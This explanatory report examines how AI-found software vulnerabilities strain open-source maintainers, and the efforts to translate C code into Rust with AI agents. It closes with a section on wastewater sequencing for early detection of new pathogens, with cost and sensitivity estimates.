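Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where far fewer flaws were repaired. By May 22 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

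There were few patches partly because maintainers had not had much time. Anthropic normally gives them 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. But several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* and Coopersmith's (2026) *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* give the May totals for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) updated these totals on its public dashboard in November. The last column below shows the average weekly change over the 23 weeks in between.

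| | May 22 | November 2 | Added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 | 640 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 190 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 180 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 150 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 23 |

At these rates, the security firms would need about three years to review the remaining candidates, even if Claude found no more. Maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported. Their true backlog is smaller than this suggests, because they will reject some of the reports and had only recently received others. More than 3,200 of the 5,087 reports went out without review by an outside firm, so some are false alarms. Even so, maintainers' capacity now limits how many flaws get fixed, so finding more candidates would not protect anyone. Halving the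 time it takes to handle a report might double the number of patches.

### The argument over 217 fixes

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger to argue that the project has achieved little. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that the November ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, up from 27 in June and 202 in September. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

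Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger lists 5,276 flaws, most of which were still unfixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that maintainers had been told about 4,866 of them and that Anthropic had yet to report another 193.

VulnCheck's figure of 15 fixes in two months is almost certainly too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German website about AI, found that only 217 of the 629 flaws Anthropic counted as patched on the dashboard had the status "fixed" in the ledger. An earlier VulnCheck analysis, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), reports a dashboard total of 421 in September. By that measure, maintainers patched about 208 flaws in the two months. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and took it as a sign that nobody was reviewing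 the ledger carefully.

Even the figure of 629 omits much of what Glasswing did. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, and KIberblick points out that those fixes never enter the ledger. Some open-source maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic has Claude scan for such repairs, but said in May that it was probably missing some.

The two sides also disagree about the duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck saw the increase as proof that findings were left waiting until someone else reported the same flaws. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is little evidence of other people's discoveries. It is still bad news for maintainers, because Anthropic admits that many of the repeats were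 among the findings it had already reported to them.

VulnCheck also has a point about delay. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but each case shows that other people, some of whom may be attackers, can find a flaw while it waits in a private queue.

Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the 6,376 that security firms have reviewed. These are 17% of the total, and the firms gave priority to findings that looked serious. The 94.2% also includes flaws that were already known and ones that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of the project's effect.

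By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. Fixes lag far behind the findings, as VulnCheck says, but its claim that they have nearly stopped is wrong.

### Few flaws are ever exploited

Between January 1 and November 9, 2026, the CVE catalogue gained 93,450 entries, or about 300 a day. VulnCheck could trace 442 of them to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of those 442 (0.45%).

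This means that the number of flaws found is a poor guide to how much safer people are, and a maintainer with time for ten patches needs to know which ten matter most. It does not prove that the other 440 are harmless. Some may be too new for attackers to have used, and prompt patching can make a flaw not worth attacking.

Claude has been bad at judging how severe flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical, according to Garrity. When nine in ten reports are rated urgent, the rating doesn't help maintainers decide what to do first.

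### Sending reports that nobody has checked

On October 8, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that sends vulnerability reports straight to open-source maintainers without human review. Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company explains in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that "we remain bottlenecked on our human capacity".

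Projects must apply for Anthropic's scanning service, which is meant for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*). Each project gets a free initial scan and further free scans from time to time. The reports explain how to reproduce a flaw and, where possible, how to fix it. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should distrust and how it should rate severity. They can also pause the reports, and a 90-day deadline applies only if Anthropic later confirms a finding.

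In an early test, professional security testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption library is among the most widely used, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued the working demonstrations attached to some reports, because they let an engineer verify the flaw right away.

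The experience at curl was less happy. Anthropic sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. VulnCheck soon cited the early results against Anthropic: of the 34 reports then published, the curl team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. The final count appears in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
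- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- 3 were not bugs at all;
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

Only 11% of the 45 reports correctly identified a vulnerability, but 91% identified something that needed fixing. The scanner had rated 44 of them low severity, which helps explain why curl's results look so much worse than those from the test of serious findings. People and AI systems have also searched curl more thoroughly than almost any other program, and its maintainers had recently adopted a stricter standard for calling something a vulnerability.

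Stenberg used scripts and a lot of manual work to split the email into separate reports, which he released over several days to avoid overloading the team. Two weeks after the email, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. Stenberg observed that users rarely run into such bugs, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### More good reports than people can handle

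Until early 2026, many AI-written reports to curl described flaws that did not exist. Stenberg writes that such reports have almost vanished since spring and that the reports are now typically accurate. Accurate reports are harder to deal with because the maintainers can't dismiss them. Every one of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI to some degree, and most were hundreds of lines long.

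In response, the curl project began asking people on October 26 to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly instead of privately, a change that affects over 90% of submissions, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Anyone can now help assess the reports or propose a patch. Attackers can read them too, but that risk seems reasonable for minor flaws.

Other projects paused security work to give contributors a rest. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript software, did so from September 17 to October 6, following a similar break at curl. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the work of assessing and patching vulnerabilities in the JavaScript world. Despite the pause, the foundation published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total so far.

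### Companies that repair their own code

Flaws get fixed much faster when the organization that finds them also owns the code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. While testing a later model, Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150 alone.

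The same pattern appears among customers of Claude Security, which uses a weaker model that anyone could buy. The product scans a company's code and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, reports its confidence in each finding, the flaw's severity and how to reproduce it. It also writes instructions for a patch, which an engineer can work through with Claude's help. Customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

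These totals are not directly comparable. The customers' flaws may have been less serious, nobody outside has checked the patches, and Anthropic was promoting a product. But Anthropic's explanation for the difference is convincing. Companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with outsiders. A company can order its engineers to work on a flaw immediately, already knows how its software is meant to behave, and doesn't have to persuade a stranger that the report is worth reading.

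Large software makers also sped up their patching. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft said the number of its new patches would "continue trending larger for some time".

### How AI could relieve maintainers

Agents could take over more of the assessment of bug reports, and removing duplicates is the easiest part to automate. Judging severity is harder because it depends on how people use the software. A crash in a tool that only opens its owner's files is a nuisance, but the same crash in a server that reads messages from strangers may be a vulnerability. Many projects have never written down which inputs should be treated as untrusted. If maintainers do that once, as OSS Scanner invites them to, an agent can apply the rule to every later report.

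Stricter checking before flaws are reported also appears to increase the share that get fixed. The website KIberblick runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source projects and double-checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That rate is more than six times Glasswing's, although the sample is tiny and the results are self-reported.

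Agents can also write patches and test them with the reproducer. If it no longer triggers the flaw, the patch has at least stopped that failure. The project's existing tests can catch some of the damage a bad patch might do elsewhere. Neither check shows whether the patch suits the rest of the design or creates a new problem that no test covers. According to Stenberg, several of the scanner's patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix.

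Even a perfect patch needs somebody to accept it. That person has to read the change, and a shorter report or a proof that the program otherwise behaves as before would reduce this work. Maintainers are also responsible for who can change their code, and they cannot give that power to everyone who offers help. The xz-utils backdoor, which a trusted maintainer hid in the code, showed the danger. Maintainers therefore need people they have good reason to trust, and cheaper AI does not increase the number of such people.

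Outsiders can earn that trust by staying with a project. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools on curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. Skilled people were behind the findings, and the engineers also contributed several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, reports "nothing but positive experiences" and credits the arrangement with letting curl fix more vulnerabilities, faster than ever before. Aisle's tools did much the same job as Anthropic's scanner, but its staff took on much of the work that usually falls to maintainers.

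The Atlantic Council reports that AI companies and other technology firms gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers assess and repair flaws. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These credits pay for more AI use, but a project with too few reviewers may benefit more from funding for a reviewer's salary.

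### After the patch

Releasing and installing a patch takes less skilled labor than writing it, but often more time. Suppose finding a flaw takes two weeks, assessing and patching it takes another two, and the patch then waits four weeks for the next release. If AI made the first four weeks ten times faster, the whole process would still take about four and a half weeks instead of eight, not counting installation.

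The wait before a fix is released has also become more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret until release day protects users less than it used to. Projects often leave such hints because the repaired code may be public before the new version is out. For this reason, curl holds back its patches for serious flaws until about 48 hours before a release.

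One way to shorten the wait for a patch is to release more often. Anthropic advises developers to shorten their patch cycles, and organizations to test and install updates faster. If curl released every week instead of every eight weeks, a finished patch would wait half a week on average instead of four weeks. But everyone who builds on curl would have eight times as many versions to test and pass on. Browser makers can handle frequent releases with automatic updates, but many hospitals and utilities can't, and they would go on running the flawed version long after the patch was ready.

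## Rewriting unsafe code in a safer language

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes a whole class of flaws at once, including ones nobody has found yet, whereas patching removes flaws one at a time. Few projects did this, because a rewrite took years of skilled labor. AI agents can now translate code for a few cents a line, so most of the remaining work is checking that the new program behaves like the old one and persuading people to switch.

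### What a memory error is

Suppose a program stores four numbers side by side in memory and a user asks for the tenth. If the program is written in C, a language from the 1970s that most operating systems still depend on, it will typically return whatever is stored where a tenth number would be, which could be part of somebody's password.

Heartbleed was a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014. To check that a connection was still alive, a computer could send a server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the message back. The server did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word plus almost 64,000 characters from neighboring memory, sometimes including encryption keys. According to Bradley and Sastry in *The Great Refactor*, at least half a million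 servers had the flaw, and cleaning up cost an estimated $500 million or more.

Rust stores each list's length with the list. The compiler, which turns source code into machine code, adds a check before any access that it cannot show is safe, so the program stops if it tries to read the tenth number in a list of four. Another common memory error is using a piece of memory after releasing it, when it may already hold something else. Rust gives each piece of memory a single owner, and the compiler rejects any program that could use the memory after its owner has released it.

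These protections have limits. A program that stops is better than one that leaks keys, but it can still do damage. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) traces a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to a Rust program that expected a value and found none. Programmers can also mark parts of their code "unsafe", which lifts some of the compiler's rules, and they have to do so when Rust exchanges data with C. The compiler also has bugs. In December, Anthropic reported that Claude had written a five-line program with no unsafe code that reads memory it has already freed (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). The bug went unnoticed for more than seven years, so ordinary programs probably seldom run into it.

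### How many flaws Rust would prevent

The usual estimate is that memory errors account for about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. It comes largely from big products such as Google's Chrome browser and Microsoft Windows.

Android has the best long-term record of what a safer language can do. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, and then to below 20% in 2025, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 a year to fewer than 50, according to the software company Curtail. But Google mostly left Android's old C and C++ code in place and wrote new code in Rust, so fewer memory errors entered the system while engineers kept fixing the old ones. Android is therefore strong evidence for Rust but much weaker evidence for translating old code that nobody is changing.

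The 70% estimate also fits some programs badly. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that of the 81 vulnerabilities the curl project confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November, only 14, or 17%, were mistakes that a language like Rust would probably have prevented. Heavy scrutiny may already have removed most of curl's memory errors. Leading Linux developers disagree about how much Rust would help the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks it would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities, while Linus Torvalds stresses that it does nothing about logic errors.

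### The Great Refactor and its budget

Bradley and Sastry proposed the Great Refactor in August 2025. A new nonprofit would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would start with libraries that much other software depends on but few people maintain, especially those that read complicated files or network messages from untrusted sources. The US government would pay for most of the project, and technology companies would pay for 30–40%.

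| Item | Cost over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff | $69.9 million | 71% |
| Grants to maintainers | $10 million | 10% |
| Rent, legal costs, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million | 8% |
| AI use | $5 million | 5% |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | $5 million | 5% |
| Total | $98.15 million | |

The whole project would cost about 98 cents per line of code, of which AI accounts for 5 cents. Wallach, who manages a translation program at DARPA, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 a line. If both figures were right, automation would cut the cost about a thousandfold. Further cuts in AI prices would reduce the project's budget by at most 5%.

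The $5 million for AI looks about right given what others have since spent. One person who used agents to translate curl's 185,000 lines this autumn claims to have paid $8,600, or 4.6 cents a line. At that price, 100 million lines would cost $4.6 million.

The budget for people is less convincing. The largest staff group, 15 Rust engineers, would validate the translations. Even if they did nothing else for five years, each would have to check about 6,000 lines every working day, far more than anyone can review carefully, so the plan works only if machines do nearly all the checking. The grants are also small. If the average library had 100,000 lines, the project would cover 1,000 libraries and could give each one $10,000, which would not pay a maintainer for long. However, Bradley and Sastry intend the grants for only some projects.

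Nobody appears to have funded the Great Refactor, and it has not translated any code. In July 2026, the think tank IFP's web page *The Great Refactor* (2025) still listed it among projects that "need people to build them". Evidence about whether the idea works therefore has to come from other projects that rewrite code.

### Where the $2 billion in savings comes from

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save $2 billion. They assume that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that an exploited one causes $4.8 million in damage on average, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. The expected cost of one memory error is then

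$3,000 + 0.5% × $4.8 million = $27,000

Savings of $2 billion correspond to about 74,000 memory errors. If memory errors are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the 100 million lines contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. The proposal does not state this density, but it is plausible. A comment on abraham's *Rust in Android*, a discussion of a Google blog post, cites Google's figures of about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ and 0.2 per million lines of Rust.

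The savings depend heavily on the share of flaws that attackers exploit:

| Share exploited | Incidents prevented | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0.2 billion |
| 0.05% | 37 | $0.4 billion |
| 0.1% | 74 | $0.6 billion |
| 0.5% | 370 | $2.0 billion |
| 1% | 740 | $3.8 billion |

The assumed 0.5% is close to the 0.45% that VulnCheck found among the published flaws it traced to Anthropic. But the estimate applies the 0.5% to every flaw in the code, including those nobody would ever have found, which cost nothing to fix and do no harm. If people would have found only one flaw in ten, the savings drop to $200 million. If memory errors also make up 17% of flaws, as at curl, instead of 70%, the savings drop to about $50 million, half the project's cost. AI increases the savings, because cheap searches for flaws make an attacker more likely to find any given one.

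A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. If each incident costs $4.8 million, the project would pay for itself by preventing about 20 of them. That seems achievable for code used this widely, provided people adopt the new versions and the rewrites don't introduce serious new flaws.

### What DARPA's program has found

DARPA began its own attempt, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), in June 2025 with six teams. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from four universities, received $5 million. DARPA's *TRACTOR* describes the goal as automatic translation that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code.

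Older tools fall well short of this. Wallach shows a C program whose main function is one line that greets the user by name. A mechanical translator turns it into more than 30 lines of Rust with the essential parts marked `unsafe`, so the new version is harder to read and barely safer.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool for the program, which uses language models to translate C into Rust. The tool translates one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. A compiler setting rejects any unsafe code in the translation itself. The tool then adds a thin layer, which may contain unsafe code, so that the remaining C code can call the new Rust code. If tests exist, the tool runs them on the half-translated program and tries again when one fails.

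Intel tried translating 80 small C projects, chosen for their tricky use of memory, into a safer language. The translations made with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much weaker model than the best now available, passed 99.4% of the individual tests, but only 75 projects passed every test.

For a larger trial, the researchers translated a 112,000-line program built on libgit2, a library that manages the history of source code. They left out its tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. The translation cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or roughly $2,500. It compiled without any unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. The model had left some functions empty, and one line compared the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents. A developer working with an AI agent spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs. The official benchmark then ran without crashing,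 and one important command gave exactly the same output as the original program, but these checks fall well short of testing everything the program does.

Wallach argues that translating a program is easier than producing evidence that the translation behaves like the original, because old code often has few tests. AI can also help write tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 C libraries, at an average cost of $13 per library. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches in the code, the points where a program can go one way or the other. Translations guided by these tests were as good as those guided by expert-written tests.

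### How Google checked its new image library

In September 2026, Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* described a rewrite the company already uses of giflib, a library that reads GIF images. The original has only about 3,000 lines of C, but it is a natural target because it handles files from strangers. According to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Gemini wrote the Rust version, and engineers corrected its handling of memory ownership and the boundary with C code.

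Google checked the result with differential testing, in which a program gives the same file to the old and new versions and compares their output bit by bit. Any difference means at least one version is wrong or they handle an undefined case differently. Google ran more than 30 million real GIFs through both versions, then spent six days fuzzing, with 200 million runs on generated inputs.

The fuzzing exposed two problems in the original C code. One was a mishandled case in decompression. The other, introduced by an earlier patch, let the program write outside its memory. Outside researchers later reported the same flaw publicly, but by then Google's own systems were running the Rust version and were not vulnerable. The new library is about as fast as the old one. Google also removed the sandbox that had isolated image decoding from the rest of its systems. This cut some delays, but the sandbox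 would have contained any mistake in the remaining unsafe code.

Giflib is close to the easiest possible case, because the right output for an image is well defined and Google controls the systems that use the library. Reaching 100 million lines would also take more than 30,000 libraries of that size. WhatsApp used the same kind of testing on a larger project, replacing 160,000 lines of C++ that handled media files with 90,000 lines of Rust, according to sysdesign-wiki.

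### Rewrites of half a million lines and more

Size alone no longer prevents a rewrite. GitHub used its own agents to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding assistant in 800,000 lines of Rust. The company says in Toub (2026), *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, that such a project "wasn't affordable before agents". According to Botmonster Tech, the project took three months. At that pace, about ten teams could produce 100 million lines by 2030.

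The Copilot port shows what agents can do, but it doesn't show a gain in memory safety because the old code was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a better example of such a gain. Its old language, Zig, leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves, and Bun (2026) lists many crashes caused by using memory after freeing it. Agents translated Bun's 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and supplied an unreleased model for the work, so an ordinary project could not have counted on the same help at the time.

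GitHub and Bun were also rewriting their own software, an advantage that a nonprofit translating other people's libraries would not have.

### New mistakes in the new version

A rewrite can introduce flaws that the old program lacked. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, finished replacing its basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions in its 26.10 release. An audit by the security company Zellic had found 113 problems in the new commands, 44 of which were listed in the public CVE catalogue. The problems were logic errors, such as a way to bypass the safeguard that stops the delete command from erasing the entire system, and none was a memory error.

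Several of Ubuntu's problems were race conditions, in which an attacker swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Differential testing of the kind Google used would probably miss these, because both versions give the same answer unless somebody interferes at the right moment. Ubuntu kept the old copy, move and delete commands for an extra release while eight such bugs remained open.

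Testing also cannot determine what the new program should do. Wallach's greeting program crashes if the user gives no name. The mechanical translation keeps the crash, while a careful programmer would print the greeting with the name left blank. Fixing the crash is plainly better here, but another program may rely on an old library's odd behavior. Runtime Verification, which rewrote a small part of the Linux kernel, tags and documents every place where its Rust departs from the C, so a maintainer can review the differences without reading the whole translation. A full proof that the versions agree would be stronger, but it would have to leave out the bugs the rewrite is meant to remove.

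### Who looks after the translation

A maintainer who has worked in C for twenty years may be unable to judge a Rust version, let alone repair it. Bradley and Sastry plan to address this by involving maintainers early and giving them AI tools. Agents can explain and change Rust code, but a maintainer who relies on agents gives up much of the understanding that makes the library trustworthy.

If the original maintainers refuse to adopt the translation, it becomes a rival project that has to keep up with changes to the original. Curl's developers made over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes, during the roughly three weeks agents took to translate it. The translation was out of date when it was finished, and at 340,000 lines it was nearly twice as long as the original. Stenberg accepts that somebody could keep translating the roughly 11 changes a day, but he thinks a project's value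 lies in its community and its decades of stable behavior, and he opposes rewrites altogether.

This argument is strong for curl, which has an active team and relatively few memory errors, but weaker for the neglected libraries that the Great Refactor would target, where nobody is fixing 200 bugs a month. Dnsmasq, which helps devices find addresses on a network, had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers found memory errors that let attackers run their own code on home routers. Software like Dnsmasq would gain more from a translation into Rust, and the translation would not fall behind the original so fast. Such software is also less likely to have good tests, though Intel's results suggest that agents could write many of them.

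### Users who keep the old library

Google made its new giflib available to everyone, but other companies' products remain exposed until their makers switch. Switching is easiest when a new library offers the same functions under the same names, as this one does, because existing programs can then use it without changes. This compatibility requires some unsafe code where the library connects to those programs, and developers can remove it only once the programs have also moved to Rust.

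Persuading a few distributors to adopt rewritten software would protect far more people than approaching users one by one, because a distributor can switch many users at once. When Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, replaced the basic commands, people received the replacements with the new release and did not have to choose them. Rudra (2026) reports in *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* that Canonical is also paying for a three-year PhD project on automatic translation, which aims to convert hundreds of thousands of lines of C.

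Rewritten code is harder to get onto home routers and industrial equipment, because their makers often build a library into the device and may never update it. A Rust version of Dnsmasq would protect new routers once manufacturers adopted it, but existing routers would stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

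## Detecting new pathogens early

A new disease can spread for weeks before doctors recognize it as new. Routine sequencing of sewage and other samples could reveal it sooner. AI agents can write the analysis software and check suspicious results, but people still have to collect the samples, pay for the sequencing and decide how to respond to an alarm. Research labor is therefore a smaller part of this work than of the software projects.

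### From a sewage sample to an alarm

People infected with a virus shed traces of it, many of which end up in the sewer. Public health agencies usually look for these traces with PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but the laboratory has to choose its target in advance, so it cannot prepare a test for a virus nobody has seen. Scientists have yet to describe most of the millions of virus species on Earth, as Cooke notes in *Preparing for the unknown*.

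Metagenomic sequencing means reading all the genetic material in a sample, without choosing in advance which organisms to look for. To sample sewage for sequencing, a device at a treatment plant collects small amounts over 24 hours. Technicians remove as many of the bacteria as they can and load the remaining genetic material into a sequencing machine. The machine produces millions or billions of reads, each a short stretch of genetic code. Software compares the reads with the genomes of known organisms and flags the worrying ones for analysts. If the analysts think a finding is real, they tell the local health department, which can order further tests, warn hospitals or wait.

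The main difficulty is that only about one in 10,000 sequencing reads from sewage comes from a human virus. Most of the rest come from bacteria, including many that live in the sewer pipes. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023) found untargeted sequencing too insensitive for tracking how viruses evolve and spread. Laboratories have since begun to sequence far more of each sample.

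### A network covering 13 million people

The largest public collection of such data comes from CASPER, a coalition of mostly university laboratories across the United States. One of its main members is SecureBio, a Boston-area nonprofit whose detection team was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until early 2026. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The laboratories produced about a billion read pairs per sample (a pair comes from the two ends of one fragment) and 1.2 trillion in all. The data show the same rises and falls in COVID-19 and influenza A as PCR-type tests and clinical records, as well as which variants of the COVID-19 virus were spreading nationally.

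*Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes two ways SecureBio searches its sequencing data. One program raises an automatic alert when reads match a known pathogen of concern. Another looks for signs of genetic engineering, and an assembly program then reconstructs the sequence around any suspicious read for analysts to examine. The second search once found an engineered version of cytomegalovirus, a common human virus. It was harmless and came from vaccine development work at one of the monitored sites.

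SecureBio (2026) reports that the network had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. In one case it picked up a single infected person in an area of more than a million people. These detections reveal little about how reliable the network is, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed. CASPER also found mumps virus at a site downstream from an international airport. The virus exactly matched a vaccine strain used only outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveler.

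CASPER's fastest time from taking a sample to notifying a health department is seven days. SecureBio sees a way to cut this to five days and, with much more money, eventually to three.

### How many people would catch the virus first

To estimate how early a wastewater monitoring network could detect a new virus, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) combined sewage data from several studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time (*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*).

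They calculated what share of the reads comes from a virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. For the COVID-19 virus in sewage from the San Francisco Bay Area, the share was 2.4 in 10 million. Suppose the alarm goes off once the laboratory has seen 100 reads of the virus, counting all the weeks since the outbreak began. By the time 1% of people have caught the virus, the laboratory can expect to have seen its weekly number of reads multiplied by that share. To reach 100, it therefore needs

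100 / 0.00000024 ≈ 420 million reads a week

which is close to the published figure of 430 million. Raising the alarm at 0.01% would take 100 times as many reads. In a city of a million, that is the difference between 10,000 people having caught the virus and 100.

The table shows results for three sets of US samples from 2020 to 2022. The weekly costs are the published yearly costs divided by 52, and they cover one site.

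| Source of sewage | Virus's share of reads if 1% catch it in a week | Reads needed per week for an alarm at 1% | Cost per week, alarm at 1% | Cost per week, alarm at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1 in 4 million | 430 million | $2,800 | $38,000 |
| Southern California | 1 in 16 million | 1.7 billion | $5,200 | $151,000 |
| Ohio | 1 in 2.6 billion | 260 billion | $227,000 | over $19 million |

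The virus was about 600 times as common in the Bay Area reads as in the Ohio reads, after Grimm and colleagues adjusted for the number of people infected. Part of the difference may come from rainwater and farm waste diluting what people shed into the sewers, and part from how each laboratory prepared its samples. A city could therefore spend a great deal on sequencing and still detect outbreaks poorly. The amount of sequencing needed also depends on the virus. The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that detecting a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people have had it would typically take three runs a week on a machine that can produce about 25 billion reads per run.

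At CASPER's typical depth of a billion read pairs, counting each pair as one read, a site with weekly samples like the Bay Area's would reach the alarm threshold of 100 viral reads when 0.43% of people had caught the virus. With samples like Southern California's it would take 1.7%, and with samples like Ohio's the site would never reach the threshold.

The outbreak also keeps growing while the laboratory works. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week. A sample taken when 0.43% of people had caught the virus would then, after a seven-day delay, raise the alarm when about 2% had caught it. Cutting the delay to three days would lower that to about 0.9%. Getting the same improvement from sequencing alone would take two and a half times as many reads.

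These estimates depend on the threshold of 100 reads, which Grimm and colleagues chose for illustration. They also tried thresholds from 10 to 1,000, and the sequencing required is proportional to the threshold. The samples are several years old, and sequencing has become cheaper and laboratory methods have improved since.

### Getting more virus into the sample

Laboratories can sequence less by using probes that pull chosen viruses out of the mixture. A set of probes for about 40 respiratory viruses cut the weekly cost of an alarm at 0.01% from $38,000 to $1,300 in the Bay Area samples, and from $151,000 to $5,500 in the Southern California samples. But probes help mainly with viruses their designers had in mind, so they cannot replace untargeted sequencing for discovering new ones.

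Sampling aircraft waste is another way to get a stronger signal, and it covers the travelers most likely to carry a virus between continents. Airports grind up the waste in a few machines before it enters the sewer, so one sampling device can cover many of a day's flights. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compared waste from Boston's Logan airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses typically made up 13 times as large a share of the sequencing reads from the aircraft waste, largely because it had not traveled through miles of bacteria-lined pipes. If one person in 1,000 had COVID-19, detecting the virus would take roughly $1,000 of sequencing with city sewage and about $75 with aircraft waste.

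The comparison covers only four days at one airport in December 2023. An aircraft sample also comes from far fewer people than a sample of a large city's sewage, so it is more likely to include no one with a rare infection.

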